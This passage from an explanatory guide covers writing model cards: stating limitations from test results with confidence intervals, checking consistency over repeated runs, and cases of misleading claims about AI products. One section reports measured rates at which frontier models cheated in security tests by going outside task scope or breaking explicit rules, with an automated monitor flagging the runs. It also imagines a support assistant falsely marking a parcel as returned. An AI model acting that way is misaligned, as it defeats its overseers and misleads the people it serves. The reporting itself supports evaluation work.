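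The effect of access rules depends on how well they are checked. A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* barred customers from using the service for anything they had not named when they applied. Customers originally had to reapply to add a use, but according to Microsoft's *Data and Privacy* page, they could later add one by attesting to it. Attestation is quicker and still leaves a record, but the provider may learn little about whether the new use is a good idea.

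A provider can also remove the feature. Microsoft advises against using Face API to infer emotions, gender identity or age, and has retired the general-purpose features that classified emotion, gender, age, smiles and makeup. Customers can't ignore that exclusion, but they also lose harmless uses. The smile detector from 2018 was meant for jobs like finding photographs of people smiling, which Face API's general features no longer support. Microsoft has kept a few exceptions for accessibility, such as its Seeing AI app for blind people.

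Default settings are a milder option. Nova Act's development kit blocks file uploads unless the developer switches them on, and AWS recommends enabling them only when a workflow needs them. This won't stop a determined developer, but it prevents someone from exposing files by accident. It also shows the warning to the person writing the code, who may never have opened the service card.

Finally, the model or a filter can refuse a request. In AWS's tests, Nova Act blocked 96.4% of the company's own set of harmful requests, such as requests to commit fraud or help make weapons. The rest got through, so AWS also recommends limiting which websites the agent can visit. Refusals work best when the problem is visible in the request. A toxicity classifier can't detect from a comment whether a moderator will read it before deletion, and a language model usually can't detect whether staff will check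 its draft.

The maker of a downloadable model can't use most of these measures. Meta can train Llama to refuse some requests and supply separate filters, but the developer decides whether to run the filters and can retrain the model. The retailer can enforce many exclusions itself, whichever model it buys. If the card excludes issuing refunds without human approval, the engineers can let the assistant look up orders but allow only staff to issue refunds.

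## Turning test results into stated limitations

A provider that excludes a use because the model failed at it should be able to point to the failure. A tested limitation is a weakness reported with a named test and its result. For example, "The model answered 162 of 200 Polish refund questions correctly" helps the retailer compare models, estimate how many shoppers would get a wrong answer and decide whether staff need to check the replies. "Quality may vary by language" is of little use for these decisions because it includes no test result.

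### From an intended use to a limitation

1. Take one intended use from the card, such as answering shoppers' questions about orders and refunds.
2. List the conditions likely to affect it. For the retailer these include the language, spelling mistakes, photos, discounted orders and the length of the chat.
3. Build a slice of test questions for each condition that matters, with an agreed correct answer to every question.
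4. Set a pass mark for each slice, in writing, before anyone sees a result.
5. Run the exact snapshot several times, with the system prompt and settings that customers are likely to use.
6. Compute the share correct in each slice and a 95% interval around it.
7. Write a limitation for every slice that falls short, and list the slices that were too small to judge.

Step 3 takes the most work, partly because answer keys contain mistakes. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of questions that are easy for people but that at least one AI model had got wrong. They started with 315 groups of related questions and dropped 64 because too few people could solve them. They audited the remaining 251 groups and removed another 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults. A provider that skips this audit may mistake errors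 in its own test for limitations of the model.

Each slice also needs enough questions. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and the model's true accuracy in Polish is 80%. About 85 questions would give the provider an 80% chance of a clear fail. If the true accuracy is 85%, the provider would need about 315 questions for the same chance. A provider with money for 1,200 questions can therefore test only a few conditions reliably. If it spreads the questions over many more, it is likely to miss shortfalls of this size.

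The provider has to set the pass mark before it sees the results, because almost any result looks acceptable to a team that wants to launch. A provider that sees 81% in Polish can easily persuade itself that 80% was always a sensible standard. One way to choose the mark is to give the same questions to experienced support staff, who also make mistakes. A pass mark of 100% would have failed the people tested on Kelly and colleagues' final set. Individually, they answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the set included only questions that at least three of four people had solved.

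### A support assistant in four languages

Suppose a provider tests a support assistant on 1,200 questions and it answers 1,099 (91.6%) correctly. The pass mark is 90% for each language. A card that reported only the overall figure would suggest that the model had passed.

To judge each language, the provider needs an interval as well as a percentage. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that would make the observed result unsurprising. If the true accuracy were *a*, the observed share *p* in a test of *n* questions would usually fall within 1.96 standard errors of it, and each standard error would be √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). Solving for the two values of *a* at the edge of that range gives the formula, in which *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

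(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For Polish, *p* is 0.81 and *n* is 200. The first part of the numerator is 0.81 + 0.0096 = 0.8196, and the part after the ± is 1.96 × 0.0282 = 0.0552. Dividing both by 1.0192 gives 0.804 ± 0.054, so the interval runs from 75.0% to 85.8%.

| Language | Correct answers | Share | 95% Wilson interval | Result against 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
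| English | 582 of 600 | 97.0% | 95.3% to 98.1% | Pass |
| Spanish | 285 of 300 | 95.0% | 91.9% to 96.9% | Pass |
| Polish | 162 of 200 | 81.0% | 75.0% to 85.8% | Fail |
| Vietnamese | 70 of 100 | 70.0% | 60.4% to 78.1% | Fail |
| All four | 1,099 of 1,200 | 91.6% | 89.9% to 93.0% | Unclear |

English and Spanish pass because their whole intervals lie above 90%, while Polish and Vietnamese fail because theirs lie below it. Vietnamese has the widest interval because it had the fewest questions, but even its upper end is almost 12 points below the threshold.

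The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of languages in the test, in which half the questions were in English. A shop with equal numbers of shoppers in each language would get about 86% correct from the same model. The retailer would need to reweight the results to match its own shoppers, which it can do only if the card gives results for each language.

The resulting entry might read as follows. The model name, the date and the detail about the Polish errors are invented.

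> We tested `example-2-2026-10-01` on October 12, 2026, on 1,200 typed questions about orders and refunds, with the refund policy in the system prompt. We had set a pass mark of 90% for each language. English (97%) and Spanish (95%) passed. Polish and Vietnamese failed. The model correctly answered 162 of 200 questions in Polish (81%; 95% interval 75% to 86%) and 70 of 100 in Vietnamese (70%; 95% interval 60% to 78%). In 22 of the 38 wrong Polish answers, it confused returning an item with getting the money back. The model is not suitable for answering shoppers in Polish or Vietnamese unless staff check each reply. We did not test other languages.

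The detail about the wrong Polish answers comes from reading them and may be the most useful part for an engineer. The Polish word *zwrot* can mean either a return or a refund, so the retailer could reword its policy to keep the two apart. It would then have to test the change on new questions, because a fix made for 38 known mistakes will probably score better on those 38 questions than on others.

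Staff checks could bring both languages up to the pass mark. If tests showed that staff caught three-quarters of the mistakes, only about 5% of Polish replies and 7.5% of Vietnamese ones would still be wrong.

### When the result is unclear

Many slices produce neither a pass nor a fail. If the model answered 43 of 50 questions about gift cards correctly, its score would be 86%, with an interval from 74% to 93%. The interval includes the pass mark, so the provider can't tell whether the model is good enough. If accuracy stayed at 86%, the provider would need about 220 questions to show a clear failure. Until then, the card should give the count and describe the result as inconclusive. Leaving the slice out would be worse, since the retailer might assume that nobody had found any reason for concern.

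Testing many slices produces false alarms. A slice whose true accuracy is exactly 90% will produce a clear fail by chance about once in 40 tests. A provider that sorts its results by language, product, length and time of day will eventually find a slice that looks much worse than it is. If nobody chose that slice beforehand, the provider should retest it with fresh questions before reporting a limitation. It should also retest surprisingly good slices, which it may be less inclined to doubt.

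The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen for the test. It doesn't account for errors in the answer key or for differences between the test questions and what shoppers type. If translators wrote all 200 Polish questions in careful, formal sentences, the true figure for hurried shoppers could be well below 75%.

### No failures in 300 tests

A provider may run hundreds of tests for a serious error, such as inventing a refund policy, without seeing a single case. That result supports a weaker statement on the card than "The model does not invent policies."

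If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Solving (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time. For small rates, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The failure rate could therefore still be about 3% after 100 tests with no failures, or about 1% after 300.

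A retailer with 10,000 chats a month could therefore see 100 invented policies a month from a model that passed all 300 tests. The accurate sentence is "We saw no invented policies in 300 tests, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 1%." To lower that limit to 0.1%, the provider would need 3,000 tests with no invented policies.

The Wilson formula is slightly more cautious. Given enough attempts, most of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested could solve at least one question in each of the 136 groups. The researchers reported that perfect score with an interval from 97.3% to 100%, which allows a failure rate of up to 2.7%. The simpler rule gives a limit of 3/136, or 2.2%, because it places the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

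### One run and one wording

So far the support assistant has answered each question once. Its answer may change when a shopper asks again tomorrow or when another shopper phrases the question differently. *Humanity's First Exam* measures both effects. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. Each group contains an original question and three variants that change details such as names, clause order or picture layout but require the same skill. Every model answered every question six times.

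Suppose a model gets one question right in five of six runs. Its accuracy on a single try is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and five of them avoid the wrong answer, so the chance that four runs chosen at random are all right is 5/15, or 33%. If all four questions in the group had the same results, the chance of getting all 16 answers right would be (1/3)⁴, or about 1%. But any four of the runs include at least one correct answer, so a provider that reported the best of several attempts could hide the problem completely.

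The five most reliable models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right in only 85.8% of groups. The differences within a single company were much larger.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers in a group correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
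| Google Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

Smaller models are cheaper, so a retailer may well read about the flagship and then choose a smaller one for support chats. Even closely related models can differ. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 answers right in 44.7% of groups, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 56.8%. Google DeepMind therefore has a good reason to state each Flash model's limitations in its own card rather than refer readers to another Flash model's card.

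Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got every answer right in 67.6% of groups when it could reason at length, but in only 35.3% at low effort. A retailer that wants quick, cheap replies will probably use low effort, so a score from the highest setting could badly mislead it. The card should state the setting beside the score.

An average over different kinds of task can hide a weak area, as it did for Polish. Gemini 4 Carbon got every answer right in 97.5% of the groups on mathematics and following rules, but in 69.9% of those on vision. A retailer that accepts photos of damaged coats needs a separate result for photos. Refusals also belong in their own column, since they usually harm the retailer less than wrong answers do. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the harmless requests in this set, which lowered the share of groups it got entirely right from 67.4%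 to 63.0%.

These rates are too pessimistic for ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed in an earlier round. They also gave the models no system prompt or tools. GPT-6 Luna shouldn't be expected to get a quarter of the retailer's refund questions wrong. The result most likely to apply to the retailer is the gap between succeeding on a single try and succeeding consistently, though its size will depend on the questions.

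Providers can also use repeated runs to decide what sort of limitation to state. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times in a row, so nearly all its errors recurred on the same questions. A provider can find and describe recurring errors, and often work around them. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got right. For these intermittent errors, the provider can do little more than report how often they occur.

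Repeating questions doesn't make a test larger, however. If the provider ran its 200 Polish questions five times and treated the 1,000 answers as independent, the interval would shrink to between 78% and 83%, which is too narrow because five answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The simplest solution is to count a question as correct only if all five answers are correct, and to keep *n* at 200. Kelly and colleagues used a more flexible method. They drew whole groups at random, with repeats allowed, recalculated the score for each draw and took the range that covered 95% of the results.

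### Rare misconduct and small gaps

An assistant with access to orders can also fail by breaking a rule, for example by marking a parcel as returned to close a complaint. The UK's AI Security Institute has measured something similar in cybersecurity tests. It counts a run as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor labels each run based on the model's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor can miss cases, the institute treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

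The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs of each model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. A single clean run would be very weak evidence about any of them, since even at a rate of 12.6%, five independent runs would all be clean about half the time.

The order of the three OpenAI models is also uncertain. The interval for GPT-5.4 runs from about 11% to 17%, and the one for GPT-5.5 from about 9% to 15%. If the two models cheated equally often, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. A card for GPT-5.5 could fairly report that the model cheated in roughly one run in nine, but the claim that it cheats less than GPT-5.4 would need more runs to support it.

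These rates come from security tasks, so the retailer can't use them to estimate how often an assistant would falsify a return. But they suggest that the provider should look for broken rules as well as wrong answers, and that it needs hundreds of runs to do so.

### Two classifier documents from OpenAI

OpenAI's 2026 documents for two classifiers differ sharply in what they tell customers about failures. The more recent one covers a tool that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images, including AI-generated ones. This *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*, dated November 16 (OpenAI, 2026), has separate sections on intended uses, fitting the classifier into a child safety system, performance across demographic groups and known limitations.

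Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and the classifier is for images that nobody has identified yet. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. The terms of access therefore cover the human review and reporting that are part of the classifier's intended use.

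The most important result is the difference in detection rates by race. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) notes that the main detection signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The classifier therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black and 9.7% to 15.5% of the others, which made it about two and a half to four times as likely to miss images tagged as Black. A single detection rate for all images would have hidden this difference, just as the 91.6% figure hid the results for Polish and Vietnamese.

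The number of images in each group affects how a customer should read these percentages. A rate of 61.3% could mean 19 of 31 images, with an interval from 44% to 76%, or 1,900 of 3,100, with an interval from 60% to 63%. Even the smaller sample would be strong grounds for concern, because the top of its interval is below 84.5%, although the other groups' figures have intervals too. But a safety team that wanted to know whether a later version had narrowed the gap would learn very little from 31 images.

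ROOST adds that OpenAI also reports weaker results for images of the youngest children and lists video as untested. OpenAI also warns that precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, can be very different on real traffic. Suppose a classifier finds 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. In a test set that is half abusive, nearly every flag is correct. On a platform where 100 of every million uploads are abusive, the classifier finds 85 of them and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. A platform that planned its review team around the test-set figure would have far too few reviewers.

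Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarised results from early partners, which supplemented OpenAI's own tests. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, so they can't show that the classifier works better for fal, but they give a platform some idea of what might happen after a flag. OpenAI also estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones.

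Some of the praise for this card comes from interested parties. Rodriguez's co-authors include Camille François of ROOST, which connected its free review software to the classifier for the launch, and Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2018 model card paper. Their main argument is still convincing. OpenAI looks worse than its competitors at detecting images of Black children only because it reported the result. No other maker of such a classifier had published a card, so nobody can say whether competing tools miss fewer of these images.

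The card is harder to tie to a version because OpenAI's developer guide to moderation uses the name `omni-moderation-csam-latest`, which looks like an alias that can point to different snapshots over time. The card should state which snapshot produced the 61.3%, and customers should be able to request that snapshot by name.

OpenAI identifies the exact version of its older moderation model more clearly. Its page *omni moderation latest* lists a dated snapshot, `omni-moderation-2024-09-26`, beside the alias, and OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2, 2026) has the same identifier in its title. This note explains the purpose of the model, which is free and flags harmful text and images in 13 categories. It defines each category but has no section on exclusions or known limitations.

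The note does give a score for each category, measured as the area under the precision-recall curve. This summarises how well a classifier catches harmful content without flagging harmless content, across all possible thresholds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Part of the difference may come from the test data, because the measure also depends on how common each category is in that data. A developer also cannot work out from 0.637 how many threats the model would miss at the threshold it uses to flag a message.

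The tests date from the model's release in September 2024, and all the scores are for text, although the model accepts images in six of the categories. OpenAI writes that accuracy improved across forty languages but gives no figure for any of them. It also acknowledges that the model may be biased towards some demographic groups, but doesn't tell developers which groups or how badly. The score it uses to illustrate its remedy comes from an earlier version.

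The note already contains enough for three useful limitations:

> On our text tests, the model did worst on threatening harassment (0.637) and instructions for self-harm (0.673), so we recommend having people review messages in these categories. We report no results for images and recommend testing the model on your own images before relying on it. All results are from September 2024, and we have not tested the model on newer datasets.

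OpenAI could have added these without running any new tests. The November card took much more work, including access to images that are illegal to possess, yet it is the one with results by age, race and sex. So the difficulty of testing doesn't explain the gaps in the June note very well. A more likely reason for the difference is that the November card began from a template with a space for limitations.

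### What engineers expect to go wrong

Someone has to think of a condition before anyone can build a slice for it. Usually this relies on the intuition of the engineers who made the model, and there is some evidence of where that intuition falls short. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. About 14% of the cards had a section on risks. The researchers used a language model to extract 37,401 mentions of risks and sort them into seven categories. They then sorted 869 incidents the same way, taken from the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports.

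| Category | Share of risks named in cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and limits of the system | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

Developers mostly wrote about faults in the model's output, which they can see while building it, and rarely mentioned what people might do with a model that works well. One text-to-video card, for example, lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. In one of the incidents, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada, and a reader would have to infer a lot to get from the listed risk to that kind of fraud. *RiskRAG* (2025), which describes a tool for drafting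 the risk sections of cards, also cites earlier research that found a mainly technical focus.

The comparison is weaker evidence about intuition than it appears. Of the cards' risk sections, 96% were exact copies of another card's, and the comparison counted the copies. A few widely copied paragraphs about bias could therefore account for much of the 44%. The incidents are skewed too, because the news is more likely to cover a deepfake scam than a wrong answer about a coat. The figures are also shares of a total, so a category can look neglected simply because developers wrote a lot about something else. Still, the gap between 4% and 22% is large, and copying and news coverage probably don't explain all of it.

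For the retailer, malicious use would mean a shopper inventing an earlier promise to get a refund, or pasting in a fake message from the shop's manager. An engineer who thinks only about wrong answers may never test for either. It would help to read a few dozen incidents and a month of complaints before step 2, and to ask the staff who handle fraud.

People are also poor judges of which questions a model will get wrong. Kelly and colleagues compared human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of task and found a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the tasks that people did better on. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects in a picture was among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for models. An engineer who skips questions that seem easy to save money may be skipping the ones the model is most likely to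 get wrong.

Still, the same benchmark began with social media posts by people who had noticed elementary mistakes. The researchers grouped the mistakes by the skill involved and wrote new questions to match. A hunch based on experience is often the only way to find a condition worth testing. The provider could also check its engineers' hunches by asking them to record a predicted score for each slice before the run. If they expected 92% in Polish and the model got 81%, they should be less confident about the languages they haven't tested.

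### Weaknesses that nobody has tested

The card should include some predicted limitations that no one has tested yet. For example, a Vietnamese speaker would know that many people leave out tone marks when typing quickly on a phone, which makes different words look the same. *Bán* means "sell" and *bạn* means "you" or "friend", but both become *ban*. If all 100 test questions had their marks, the 70% result doesn't cover messages without them, and there is good reason to expect worse results on those. Similarly, a support worker who has worked a few winters would expect trouble in January, when some orders fall under an extended holiday refund period and others don't.

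The provider may have no time to test these conditions before launch. Some failures can't be tested in advance at all, such as the response to a consumer law that parliament hasn't passed yet. Leaving them off the card because there is no number would deprive the customer of what the experts know. Mixing them with the tested limitations would make them look better supported than they are. They need a list of their own:

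> We tested Vietnamese only with tone marks. We expect more errors without them, because many words differ only in their marks. If your shoppers write in Vietnamese, we recommend testing this before launch. We also did not test orders covered by two refund policies. Support staff expect the model to quote the wrong one during holiday periods, so we recommend selecting the policy in your own software and giving the model only that one.

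Each entry names a condition, gives a reason and suggests something to do. By contrast, Rao and colleagues found risk entries as vague as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", which a provider could write without knowing anything about the model. A provider that can't say when or why a failure would occur doesn't yet have a limitation to put on the card.

The list should also get shorter as results come in. If the provider later tests 200 Vietnamese questions without tone marks and the model does no worse than before, the provider should report that result and remove the warning. A retailer that had been sending all such messages to staff could then stop doing so.

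## When documentation is written to sell

A provider can run every test properly and still publish a misleading card, because it also decides which results to print and how to describe them. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format, they warned that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of its creators. They also thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, "whether intended or unintended".

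The company that writes the card usually wants to sell the model, and it can mislead customers without printing a false number. Take the invented support assistant that scored 97% in English but failed its tests in Polish and Vietnamese. A sales writer could describe it like this:

| Sentence on the sales page | What the writer did | What the retailer doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| "97% accurate on support questions" | Chose the most favourable test | The figure is for English only |
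| "Passed our tests in English and Spanish" | Left out the failures | The model failed in Polish and Vietnamese |
| "97% accuracy out of the box" | Omitted the settings | The testers had put the refund policy in the system prompt |
| "Our support models score up to 97%" | Quoted a different version | Nobody tested the cheaper model that the retailer wants |
| "Industry-leading multilingual support" | Used a superlative in place of conditions | Which languages, which competitors and which test |

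Companies have done versions of all five in real documents. For three cases from 2024 and 2025, there is enough evidence to compare the claim with the product.

### Llama 4 Maverick

On April 5, 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta called it "the best multimodal model in its class" and credited it with "industry-leading performance in image and text understanding". One sentence both claimed that Maverick was good value for money and cited a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". LMArena, earlier called Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model.

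The score of 1417 came from an experimental version of the model, not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. In more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons that LMArena released, the experimental version consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AI News reported that the public version did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

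Meta had a partial defence. LMArena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of its entry, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged. The announcement also used the word, but readers had to notice it and work out that the score belonged to a model they couldn't get.

The leaderboard entry was `Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental`, but the public model was `Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct`. Engineers could have seen the mismatch in the identity field if Meta had printed the tested identifier beside the score.

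### Picking the best of many versions

Meta had also tested many versions before releasing Llama 4. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers and found 27 unnamed Meta models on the leaderboard in the month before that release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. A provider could see how each variant scored, release the one it preferred and leave the other scores unpublished.

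This inflates the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each score reflects the model's real strength plus some luck in who voted and what they asked, and the highest score probably includes more good luck than average. If *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the scores of *n* equally good variants, the expected value of the largest is greater than that of any one of them, provided that *n* is at least 2 and the scores vary.

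Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting two identical copies of the model Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four. With the same margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of votes against an equal model, but it could move a model up several places.

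LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly pointed out that the two intervals overlap, so the scores don't show any difference in performance. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a provider that can publish 1069 and discard 1052 benefits from the noise.

The two sides also disagree about how large the advantage is in practice. Singh and colleagues' simulations are hard to rely on, partly because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated that the advantage was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and that it would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived.

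LMArena is probably right that new votes correct for luck, but they don't correct for taste. If the variants really differ, the winner is the one voters like best, and LMArena considers helping providers find it a good thing. But visitors to the site can't check an answer against the retailer's refund policy. The retailer might be better off with a variant that lost because it wrote short, plain answers.

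A provider can also train a model on the kind of questions the test uses. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The result is still a good reason for a card to disclose any training on data from the same source as the test.

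Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. In May 2025, LMArena changed its policy to mark a score as "provisional" if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The mark stays until the released model has 2,000 new votes. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the rejected variants' scores, an issue Willison had criticised LMArena for avoiding. Customers still need the provider to state how many versions it tried.

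### Workado's 98% detector

Workado sold a tool that judged whether text was written by a person or an AI. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and, from September 2023, charged $49 a month for unlimited use. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the tool used a model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text and had published for free. Workado had not built or trained the model itself.

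The claim and the evidence were far apart:

| | Workado's advertising | What the FTC found |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Blog posts, Wikipedia, essays and more | Research abstracts, half by people and half by ChatGPT |
| AI systems covered | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard | ChatGPT only |
| Accuracy | 98.3% | At best 74.5% on non-academic text |
| Share of AI-written text detected | Not stated separately | 53.2% for non-academic text |

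The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and Workado ran no tests on that. A model card would have exposed the problem if it had listed academic text as the intended use and reported a separate evaluation result for each kind of text. The students had published the less flattering results, but Workado, which was a customer of their model before it became a provider, dropped them from its advertising.

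Of the two lower figures, accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on all the text, while 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. If half the texts in the test were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the model was right about roughly 96% of the human-written ones. The FTC wrote that the tool would do "barely better than a coin toss" at spotting AI text, but a coin toss would also mislabel half of the human-written texts, which this model probably did not. The FTC's press release then left out what the 53.2% measures and misleadingly gave the accuracy on general-purpose content as "just 53 percent".

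The FTC's August 2025 final order bars Workado from making claims about such detectors without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) explains that Workado must also post a description of that evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The order in effect requires a company that had relied on one number to write part of a model card.

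### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000", where a hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. The Texas Attorney General's office investigated and concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

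Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. Without a published measurement, a hospital would have had to judge the claimed rate from what Pieces disclosed about it.

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces also advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001%, the same limit as its "severe" rate of less than one per 100,000. A hospital would need to know how "critical" errors differ from "severe" ones, and which errors count as neither. It would also need to know whether the rate is per 100,000 summaries or per 100,000 of something else, such as sentences. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, up to about 54 of those summaries would contain a severe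 error. If it is per sentence and each summary has 20 sentences, the limit would be about 1,080.

To support a severe error rate below one in 100,000, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, by the rule for tests with no failures. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years for one full-time clinician. Pieces could have collected corrections from many hospitals instead, but staff don't notice every mistake. The hospitals could have judged the claim themselves if a metrics field had defined "severe", named the unit and given the number of outputs reviewed.

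Texas and Pieces filed their settlement in court in late August 2024, according to Holland & Knight (2024). Pieces agreed to define its metrics clearly in its advertising or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. It must also tell customers about the product's intended use, known limitations and harmful misuses. The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces can ask the state to end it after one.

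### What belongs beside a score

In each case, the missing information would have fitted into a few lines. The following example, with invented details, shows how a provider could supply it for a support model.

| Item | How the provider could word it |
|---|---|
| Exact version | "We tested `example-2-2026-10-01`, the same model that customers get under that name." |
| Prompts and tools | "The system prompt contained a 600-word refund policy. The model could look up orders. We set reasoning effort to low." |
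| Runs and versions tried | "We ran each question five times and report the average. We compared four candidate models, then tested the winner on new questions." |
| Who ran the test | "Our staff ran it. An outside firm, which we paid, wrote the questions." |
| Uncertainty | "The score was 92%, with a 95% interval from 90% to 93%." |
| Results that went badly | "We ran three support tests. On refunds for discounted orders, this model scored 84% and the previous one 88%." |

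The new questions in the third row remove the part of the winner's score that came from luck. Little of this is new, since Mitchell and colleagues had already asked makers to explain how they calculated uncertainty, for example by averaging five runs.

The format of the questions can matter as much as the prompt. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on a test about solving problems in virology laboratories, the same as the older o1, when the models had to pick one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which made the test, later ran a harder version in which the models had to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a difference the easier format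 had hidden.

OpenAI probably wasn't trying to mislead anyone here. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI had released the report, and OpenAI clearly explained a similar change to another test. The example also shows that when a test measures a dangerous skill, a provider looks better if its new model seems no more capable than the old one.

Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results only with those of earlier Gemini models, which made the new model look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. For the retailer, the useful comparison would be with its own support staff.

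### Two proposed standards

Several researchers have turned these requirements into checklists. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their standard covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks, but most of it would suit a test of refund answers too. It has six categories:

- the threat that the test addresses, with a sample question and the results that would cause concern
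- the number and type of questions, and how people or software graded the answers
- the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active, and the prompting methods
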